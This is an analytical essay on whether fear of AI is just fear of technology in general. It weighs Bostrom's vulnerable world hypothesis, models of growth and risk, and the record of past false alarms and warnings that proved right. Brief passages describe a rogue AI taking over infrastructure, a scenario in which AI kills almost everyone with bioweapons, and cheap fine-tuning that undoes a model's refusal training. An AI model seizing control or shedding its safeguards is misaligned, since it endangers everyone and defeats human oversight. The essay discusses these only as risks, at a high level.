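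Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. If the American government had closed physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Governments could have confiscated batteries and banned glass, but pieces of glass would still have been everywhere. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people today. Bostrom's optimistic version of the story ends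 with abandoned cities, constant police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing forbidden materials.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, and he defines it by three features:

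- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation in this sense can fall well short of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. He describes four ways a technology could cause such devastation.

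| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first survives |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
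| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

Hidden dangers have some precedent. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the earlier one.

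Bostrom does not conclude that progress should stop. Ruling out every black ball would mean ending nearly all invention worldwide, since he counts scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technologies too. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He considers the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, the world could protect itself by leaving the semi-anarchic condition, with extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs that the wearer was preparing an attack. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

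Many people would fear that remedy as much as the danger. Bostrom grants that such surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He doesn't say whether the protection would be worth these risks. A permanent worldwide tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, so someone who accepts the hypothesis still has to weigh the risk of tyranny against the danger that surveillance is meant to prevent.

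### The arithmetic of repeated draws

The urn can seem to imply that catastrophe is certain if people keep inventing. Suppose that each major invention has a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball. The chance of making *n* inventions without drawing one is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of catastrophe is about 10% after 100 inventions, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. A smaller risk per invention only postpones the result. The benefits of each invention might seem to justify a 0.1% risk, but enough such inventions would almost certainly lead to disaster.

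This calculation assumes that the risk never falls, but some inventions protect people against others. Suppose that each invention makes every later one 1% less risky. The risks are 0.1%, 0.099%, 0.098% and so on, and they add up to 0.1% ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 10%, even if the inventions never stop. The chance of ever drawing a black ball is slightly lower, about 9.5%. If each invention makes later ones only 0.1% less risky, the chance rises to about 63%.

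A risk that keeps falling can still lead to certain catastrophe if it falls too slowly. If the risk is one in 1,001 for the first invention, one in 1,002 for the second and so on, the chance of surviving *n* inventions is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + *n*). That chance is 10% after 9,000 inventions and approaches zero as more follow. Whether humanity can keep inventing and survive therefore depends on how quickly protection improves, which the urn alone doesn't show.

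### Nielsen on AI and recipes for ruin

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen concentrates on black balls he calls "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on its surroundings, because a germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune. It also depends on the order of invention, since long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. Some recipes may have no defence whatever the order of invention, and the only protection would be to suppress the branch of science that leads to them.

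Nielsen thinks people will probably discover a recipe for ruin if science continues under present institutions. He presents this as an opinion and explains why a detailed argument is hard to give. People don't need a superintelligence to find a route to disaster they can already describe, and anyone who knows of a good one has reason not to publish it. These reasons are sensible, but they leave outsiders with little to check. The best public evidence comes from near misses in biology. In the 2000s, researchers accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, far deadlier to mice. More recently, scientists working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones, publicly abandoned the work because immune systems might not recognise such organisms.

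In the text of a talk on superintelligence, Nielsen argues that the main danger is the power that AI would give to whoever controls it, including the AI itself if nobody else controls it. AI could find recipes for ruin sooner and reduce the expertise needed to follow them. Aligning an AI with its user's intentions would not help if the user belonged to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that made sarin gas in the 1990s. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo the training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic germs. Developers also cannot easily keep only the harmless knowledge, since quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. Nielsen concludes that much alignment research is counterproductive, because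 it makes AI easier to sell and so brings on sooner the dangers it does nothing to prevent.

One reader of the talk replied that developers could align AI to a principle such as not creating technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. This would work only if every sufficiently powerful AI followed the principle, including those that careless or hostile people build. The same reader pointed out that a rogue AI might not need a recipe for ruin, because it could deprive people of what they need to live if it controlled enough robots and infrastructure. Alignment would prevent that, so whether alignment research does more harm than good depends on how much it speeds up AI. Nielsen doesn't estimate this.

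Nielsen's argument covers all of science, but he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon, because people have dealt surprisingly well with the dangers of technology so far. The generality objection treats fear of AI as a case of fear of technology, whereas Nielsen thinks technology in general has become an urgent worry mainly because of AI.

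### Influencing the order of inventions

Differential technology development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of all technology. The policy requires some idea of which technologies will be dangerous, so he adjusts the urn metaphor by supposing that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. He would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, for example, because it could let people make bomb material with less energy and in smaller plants, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk. He would speed up the development of systems that detect disease outbreaks.

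The order in which technologies arrive matters even if people will eventually invent everything. Suppose that a new way of making pathogens creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until someone develops a defence. The total risk is 18% if the defence takes 20 years, but 5% if it takes five. The policy would help much less if an adequate defence would take centuries or is impossible. It also requires far less than a general halt. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of the policy could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world, and describes how effort could be directed towards goals other than faster science without trying to slow science down.

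The main difficulty with differential technological development is that many technologies are both protective and dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Such a shield is meant to protect a country, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack first. Vaccines can also help an aggressor who immunises his own side before releasing a disease. Bostrom's 2002 paper classed superintelligence as a technology to promote, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree now, and wonders how much such judgments depend on which danger people are discussing at the time.

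The mathematician John von Neumann denied in 1955 that anyone could separate harmful technologies from useful ones, or "the lions from the lambs". That goes too far for technologies that people understand well. Nielsen counts fire-resistant building materials and aircraft safety as clearly protective. He has much less confidence in judgments about the long-run effects of new technologies, and recommends that independent evaluators with different outlooks keep revisiting them. Contrary to the generality objection, the policy gives people who fear some technologies a consistent reason to welcome others, but it doesn't provide a way to identify the dangerous ones in advance.

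### Why faster growth might be safer

Slowing all technology down reduces the total risk only if it is safe to stay at the current level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that some dangerous technology already exists, so people who stop inventing still face its risk. If nuclear weapons carried a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, a world that kept them and never developed any protection would have a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

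Faster progress can reduce this kind of risk by shortening the time people spend at each level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage that lasts a century and carries a risk of 0.2% a year. The total risk is about 18%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 10%.

Growth also makes people richer, and richer people may pay more for safety. In a 2024 version of the work, Aschenbrenner and Trammell explain that extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, while the future they stand to lose becomes more valuable. The argument depends on the first effect being strong enough. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, a dollar is worth a hundredth as much to someone ten times richer, so giving up 1% of income reduces their welfare by only a tenth as much. If the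 value of a dollar falls only in proportion to income, the loss of welfare is the same as before. When the effect is strong, the yearly risk can rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, which pollution has followed in some countries as they grew richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Up to that rate, people can get richer faster without increasing the total risk.

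The result depends on how danger grows with the economy. In Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper, the yearly risk rises with the output of consumer goods, *C*, and falls with the output of safety, *S*. In simplified form, the risk is proportional to *C*ᵃ ÷ *S*ᵇ, where *a* and *b* measure how strongly each output affects it. If *a* is 1 and *b* is ½, society must quadruple its output of safety each time consumption doubles to keep the risk constant. Aschenbrenner concedes that if danger grows much faster than protection as the economy expands, and research yields less and less, people may be unable to avoid eventual catastrophe.

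The model also assumes that someone chooses safety spending sensibly for society as a whole. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that wealth does not remove this fear. Rich countries still keep nuclear arsenals, which supports his objection. *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes another objection, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The 2020 model ties danger to how much people consume, but the worst risks plausibly come from new technology, so consuming less might not reduce them. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* answers that ideas do no direct damage until somebody builds something with them. This answer is weaker for recipes for ruin, which by definition are cheap to build.

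Perhaps the most important assumption concerns whether danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it. If each invention carries a fixed risk, as in the urn, making the same inventions in half the time leaves the total risk unchanged. But hurrying may make each one riskier. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own statement of this exception, that faster growth raises the total risk if the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Suppose experiments carry a 0.1% risk a year for a century, and doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk. Finishing the same experiments in 50 years then raises the total risk from about 10% to about 18%.

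Even where the result holds, it gives limited support to companies racing to build AI. In their 2024 working paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an acceleration that speeds up all sectors equally, including protective technologies as well as dangerous ones. Speeding up AI alone could bring the danger sooner without speeding up the protection against it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between having and inventing to AI companies. A company that slows development spends more months with each dangerous model, and slowing down does not reduce the risk of each step to a stronger one. Delay therefore helps only if researchers use it to make later models safer. In Gan's scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops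 its models at the original pace and spends any spare computing power on more safety research. This holds even if the research is only about 70% as productive as the scenario assumes. The plan delays every milestone by the same amount, at most a year, and the company's customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. However, the scenario's figures come from forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

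## What the record of past warnings shows

People warned against writing, printing, trains and electric light, and hardly anyone now wishes that society had listened. The inductive form of the generality objection is that the warnings about AI are therefore probably wrong too. Critics can make this argument without finding a mistake in the case for concern. Similarly, most people would refuse a tenth scheme that promised to double their money if they knew the first nine had failed, even if they couldn't say what was wrong with the tenth.

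### The list of false alarms

LeCun used this argument in June 2023, in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. LeCun recalled that Socrates opposed writing because he thought it would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed printing, and that the Ottoman Empire banned it, which by some accounts hastened the empire's decline. He also recalled warnings that passengers couldn't breathe on a train going at 50 kilometres an hour. When Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same of computers 50 years earlier. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he later told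 another audience that the printing press brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism despite the resistance to it.

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) extends the argument to all important technologies in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He claims that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic, and cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper warnings. He adds that this isn't the first panic about AI. He concedes that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear, but he thinks panic makes real problems harder to deal with.

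Some of these alarms were false, such as the one about breathing on trains. Others correctly predicted harms that people later decided to accept. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and few countries have considered giving them up. The history of such alarms is therefore a good reason for optimism about technologies whose harms people can live with, but a much weaker one for optimism about a technology that might kill everyone.

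Michael Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, compares fear of AI to the reaction to the pandemic and warns against rushed regulation. He would rely mainly on existing laws, with some changes, because he sees AI as a tool with different uses in defence, commerce and medicine, and thinks each use needs its own rules. The pandemic is an awkward precedent for dismissing the danger itself, since the virus killed millions of people, though people still dispute which restrictions did more good than harm. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander recalls doctors making the opposite mistake in the early weeks of the pandemic, when they dismissed the fear that the virus could spread between people, saying there was no evidence for it.

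### Why no extinction is on record

The Pessimists Archive could never include an extinction warning that came true, because nobody would be left to add it. Historians can only find extinction warnings that were wrong or have not come true yet, however well founded some of them were. Treating the cases that remain as if they were all the cases is called survivorship bias.

Suppose humanity has made 100 major inventions, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would survive all of them about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each had only a 0.01% chance, humanity would survive about 99% of the time. But in both cases, the survivors would look back on 100 inventions and no extinctions. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can count their own existence as evidence for the lower risk.

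Survivorship bias hides only extinctions, though. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of witnesses, and if major inventions had often come close to killing everyone, some should have done damage on that scale. The ocean-going ship is probably the nearest case, since the diseases that European crews carried to the Americas may have killed 50 million people, around a tenth of everyone then alive. Nothing comparable followed from printing, railways or electric light, which is decent evidence that they were never close to causing extinction. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might be harmless until it becomes capable enough to cause extinction.

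Lists of ordinary false alarms are selective in another way, because people compile them from technologies they still use. Passengers gave up on hydrogen airships after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, so nobody mocks the people who had thought them dangerous. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. A collection of wrong predictions can't show what share of all predictions were wrong. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* answers LeCun by pointing to experts who were certain their creations were safe until people died. Those examples are just as selective, so they can't show how often experts' reassurances are wrong.

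### Choosing the past cases

Estimating a probability from history requires a reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate a base rate. In an Astral Codex Ten reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who considers the future of AI too uncertain to predict, Alexander shows that the estimate depends heavily on which class is chosen. Humanity has survived all of the hundred or so major inventions it has made since farming began, which suggests a base rate for extinction of about 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human or near-human one about a dozen times, and the predecessor disappeared each time, which suggests a base rate of about 100%. Arguing back and forth over which class to use is known as "reference class tennis", and Alexander recommends against it.

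Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Even without survivorship bias, if each invention carried a 3% risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through 100 inventions without one. At a 1% risk, the chance would be more than a third. So counting past inventions can't rule out a 1% risk from the next one. People are much more confident than this that printing was safe because they know what a printing press does.

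The figure for successor species has different problems. Species change over hundreds of thousands of years, and some early humans evolved into later species rather than dying out. Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Chimpanzees have outlasted every extinct human species, though they are less intelligent than most of those species were. People have since taken much of the chimpanzees' habitat.

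Anyone who proposes a reference class has to explain why the feature its members share affects the outcome. A car insurer charges young drivers more because age affects how people drive. It could calculate a base rate for drivers whose surnames begin with M, but would have no reason to use it. Someone who compares AI with other inventions must argue that people can control what they make, or at least stop using it when it goes wrong. Someone who compares AI with a successor species must argue that greater intelligence lets one group displace another, even if the more intelligent group is made of software. The two sides also disagree about these claims when they argue without historical comparisons.

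Warnings about AI can also be compared with past predictions of the end of the world. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins 2026) begins with Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, who told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. Viking armies had overrun the country, and their king had driven out the English one. Another Danish king ruled England two years later, but the world did not end. Wulfstan's mistake is a good reason to distrust people who treat present troubles as signs of the end. It has less bearing on an argument that describes, step by step, how a particular machine could end the world.

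In Toronto, Tegmark drew the opposite lesson from history. According to a commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, he pointed out that weapons have progressed from sticks to guns to bombs, and that the number of victims has grown from dozens to millions. The commenter thinks such rules of thumb, including LeCun's, are hard to avoid when the event is so speculative. Tegmark's version at least allows that the next invention may be more powerful than the average of the last hundred.

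### When failed warnings count as evidence

Critics also point out that people have warned about AI itself for years. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander compares this with a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander calls the patient's reasoning the generalized anti-caution argument. He says that if something will happen at an unknown point, a warning that it might happen now is not a failed prediction just because it hasn't happened yet.

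How much the patient should have learned depends on how confident the doctor was. If the doctor had put the chance of death at 5% for each dose, the patient would survive all three about 86% of the time, so survival is barely evidence against the doctor. If the doctor had said 80%, the patient would survive all three less than 1% of the time, and would have good reason to stop trusting the doctor. Either way, the three safe doses don't show that twice the highest of them is safe. Almost any drug is poisonous in a large enough quantity, so the doctor also has a reason for concern that doesn't depend on these warnings.

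The patient can still fairly complain about a doctor who objects to every dose and never says what would be reassuring. That doctor can't be proved wrong, but following the advice would have meant giving up the 250 mg dose, which might have been a cure. Warnings of this kind are useful only if they include some indication of where the danger begins.

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the usual example of a false alarm about AI. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version of the language model because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible. GPT-2 also struggled to stay on one subject for a page, so its harmlessness is little evidence about systems that can do a day's skilled work unaided. A reader at Astral Codex Ten, who had often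 seen people claim that predictions of AI danger had failed, asked for a link to one of those failed predictions.

LeCun's remark about computers has a similar weakness. People who said 50 years ago that machines might one day design better machines were early but not obviously wrong, since AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

Forecasts with dates are easier to test. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. If 2030 passes without such an attack, that ending will have been wrong, and readers will have reason to trust the group's next timetable less. Pinker also reports that Alexander himself puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and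 one in three, an estimate that is much harder to refute. If humanity survives, someone who put the chance of survival at 67% will have done worse than someone who put it at 99%, but not by enough to show which of them understood the danger better.

### A count of alleged false alarms

The most systematic evidence comes from environmental and health regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had described as regulatory overreactions. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few publications.

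Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. For the evidence, they consulted international scientific bodies first, then national ones, then research journals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
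| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes, cleared of causing some cancers but not others |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
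| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people |

The costliest of the four genuine false alarms was over swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among the vaccinated. The pandemic never came. The government spent more than $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on the lawsuits that followed.

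Hansen and Tickner doubt that this was an overreaction, given what scientists knew. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a 1% chance of another like it meant 700 expected deaths. So a warning can be worth acting on even if it later turns out to be false. But one adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials rejected the idea because distribution would take too long, but storing the vaccine would have avoided the deaths from its side effects.

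The figure of four out of 88 does not measure how often warnings prove false, because the sample contains only cases that somebody had already called overreactions, and the two conditions exclude many alarms that most people would call false. The scare about vaccines and autism led parents to refuse vaccination, but it does not count because no regulator acted on it. LeCun and Andreessen, however, are talking about warnings whether or not they led to regulation. It is also difficult to prove that something is harmless, which helps to explain why so many cases remained unsettled. The standard for a real risk, by contrast, was low enough to include the flavouring monosodium glutamate. If all 32 unsettled alarms and all 11 that regulators ignored were false, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to 53%.

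Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They still conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but their sample can't support that comparison because they did not count ignored warnings in the same way. The agency's earlier volume of case studies, from 2001, covered only warnings that people had failed to act on. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

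The study is stronger evidence against the claim that alarms about technology are almost always wrong. Critics of regulation had chosen most of these cases as examples of needless fear, yet the danger was real in nearly a third of them.

### Warnings that were right

Those 28 cases include an alleged overreaction to asbestos in schools. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 and did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos exposure at work.

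Leaded petrol followed a similar course. In October 1924 the lead compound added to petrol killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated that ending its use would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

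Governments responded faster to the warning about CFCs. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in 1974 that these gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but governments did not agree on worldwide limits until 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. According to slides from CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, action from 1987 prevented 20 million cases of skin cancer and 130 million cataracts. This success made the warning easier to doubt, and a book published in 1994 treated the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm. That is why ozone depletion is one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases.

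These precedents show that an alarm about a profitable technology can be right for decades before governments act on it. Neither they nor the fear of trains shows whether the alarm about AI is right. History is most useful for predictions about AI that resemble earlier ones, such as mass unemployment or a flood of propaganda, because people can check how the earlier predictions turned out. It also justifies giving little weight to an alarm with no explanation of how the harm would happen. Extinction caused by a superintelligence has no past cases, and estimates based on the nearest substitutes range from about 0% to about 100%.

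The three warnings also differ in the evidence behind them. Deane and Henderson could point to workers who were already ill or dead. Molina and Rowland relied on a theory, because nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone from CFCs, but chemists could test the theory's main reactions in a laboratory.

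## Whether concern must rest on present evidence

One way to answer the generality objection is to worry about a technology only when there is already evidence that it is dangerous. People would then judge AI on its own record. They would have had no reason to worry about printing, because nobody in fifteenth-century Mainz had evidence that a press could cause a catastrophe. But "present evidence" can mean several things, and under some versions of this rule people would have dismissed warnings that turned out to be right.

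### Three standards of evidence

The strictest version of the demand for present evidence accepts only harm that has already happened. A looser version also accepts observable properties of existing systems from which people can infer future harm, as chemists inferred ozone loss from the reactions of CFCs. The loosest version requires only that some observation accompany theoretical argument, without specifying how much.

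Human-made climate change shows how long a strict standard of evidence can delay concern. John Tyndall showed in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees Celsius. Charles Keeling began continuous measurements in 1958, which soon showed that the gas was accumulating. Anyone who accepted observable properties as evidence could therefore have been concerned by the 1960s. Requiring evidence of harm might have delayed that concern until 2004, when scientists estimated that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like the one that killed tens of thousands of Europeans in 2003. By then the air held a large excess of carbon dioxide, much of which will stay there for centuries.

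Environmental scientists often predict harm before anyone detects it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who observe that early researchers on warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before it was observed. The predictions prompted people to look for it. But knowing that something has a certain property does not by itself show that the result will be harmful. Arrhenius, for example, expected a warmer climate to be an improvement.

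With a new virus, the same delay lasts weeks instead of decades. Suppose 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days. There will be 400 cases after ten days and about 400,000 after 60. Officials who wait until the harm is as great as people feared will always act late, because nearly all the deaths are still to come. Doctors can learn the virus's important properties, such as whether it kills patients and passes between people, while only a few hundred people are ill, and a rule against relying on theory alone would let officials act then. It would also let them prepare for a virus that nobody has found yet, since past pandemics are evidence that there will be more.

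Requiring past harm also fails to protect the technologies it was meant to protect. Fire burned people and cars killed pedestrians early in their use, so both would have met the standard for concern, while an engineered pathogen that nobody had released would not. A critic could repair the rule by requiring past harm on the scale that people fear. But nobody can ever have evidence of a past human extinction, so the repaired rule would forbid worrying about extinction from any cause, even an asteroid that astronomers could see approaching.

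The rule against theory alone has a different weakness. It does not specify what the theory is supposed to justify, yet how much evidence people need depends on what they propose to do. When physicists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, nobody had ever exploded a nuclear bomb. Their worry was enough to justify a careful calculation, even if it was not enough to justify cancelling the test.

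Observable properties are therefore the most sensible of the three standards, as long as people may use theory to interpret them. California came close to this view after a dispute over the strictest standard. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which counts both observed harm and "theoretical prediction and scientific reasoning" as evidence.

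### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can have useful evidence about the long-run effects of AI. In an essay republished by the Free Press, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody at the beginning of printing or of the fossil-fuel era had any real idea of what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that extinction is a distant possibility but so is every other specific future. He also distrusts long arguments about the subject. He thinks people who keep arguing tend to become more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how the world might end than how a complicated society will hold together. Cowen nevertheless supports alignment research and has helped to fund it.

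Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried to reconstruct it in three ways.

One reconstruction relies on base rates. In this version, things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so only a strong argument should persuade anyone that AI will do it, and uncertainty prevents anyone from having one. Alexander asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because there was no record of earlier starships. As with inventions and successor species, the base rate depends on which past cases people choose.

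Another reconstruction counts possible outcomes, so if extinction is one of 100, its chance is 1%. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago. But someone could cut the chance of extinction to 0.5% by inventing another hundred harmless stories, without learning anything about the ship. This reconstruction wrongly treats all the stories as equally specific and equally likely. It also counts extinction as one story, when many different stories could end that way.

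The last reconstruction is that anything nobody has proved has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to doctors dismissing fears about the coronavirus before anyone had done the studies. He thinks people who can't prove something either way have to make their best guess. Calling extinction a "distant possibility" avoids making one, because the phrase could mean 1% or Alexander's own estimate of 33%, and the two would justify very different policies.

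Alexander's own rule for extreme uncertainty is not much better. He says that someone who knows nothing at all about a statement should give it a 50% chance, and that anyone who gives another figure needs an argument for it. But the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets 50% if the options are that everyone dies or that not everyone does, but a third if the options are that everyone dies, that AI takes control and spares people, or that people stay in control. Alexander found the same problem in counting stories about aliens.

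Cowen is right that arguments about obscure dangers can mislead people, and Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, gives a reason. Suppose people hear of ten possible dangers and at first give each a 10% chance of threatening human survival. If researchers can determine which of the ten are real threats, they will probably dismiss about nine. If the dangers are too hard to analyse, all ten will stay at 10%. The dangers people fear most will therefore come to be mostly ones that nobody can analyse, whether or not these are the worst. The fact that a worry has lasted for twenty years makes it neither more nor less likely to be true.

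*Dark Speculation* (2025) takes Cowen's point about uncertainty further by arguing that people cannot even list everything frontier AI might do, so the probabilities they assign lose much of their meaning. But it suggests speculating more about possible harms, whereas Cowen would have people speculate less.

Cowen also argues that society cannot choose to stay as it is, whereas someone who doesn't know whether a plane can land safely can refuse to board it. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so the future will be radically uncertain with or without advanced AI, and AI at least gives people something in return. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that delay is safe. But his case for going ahead depends on his own predictions, including that waiting would leave the field to China and that international cooperation isn't a real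 option. He accepts that people can make short-term predictions, though imperfectly, so those who fear AI can also compare the dangers of going ahead with the dangers of waiting.

### How large harms lower the bar

Even someone as uncertain as Cowen has to decide which dangers deserve attention. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to the risks of today's systems.

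Price supports the rule with examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home someone who is having one is far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because they consider convicting the innocent worse. In both places, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would do more damage.

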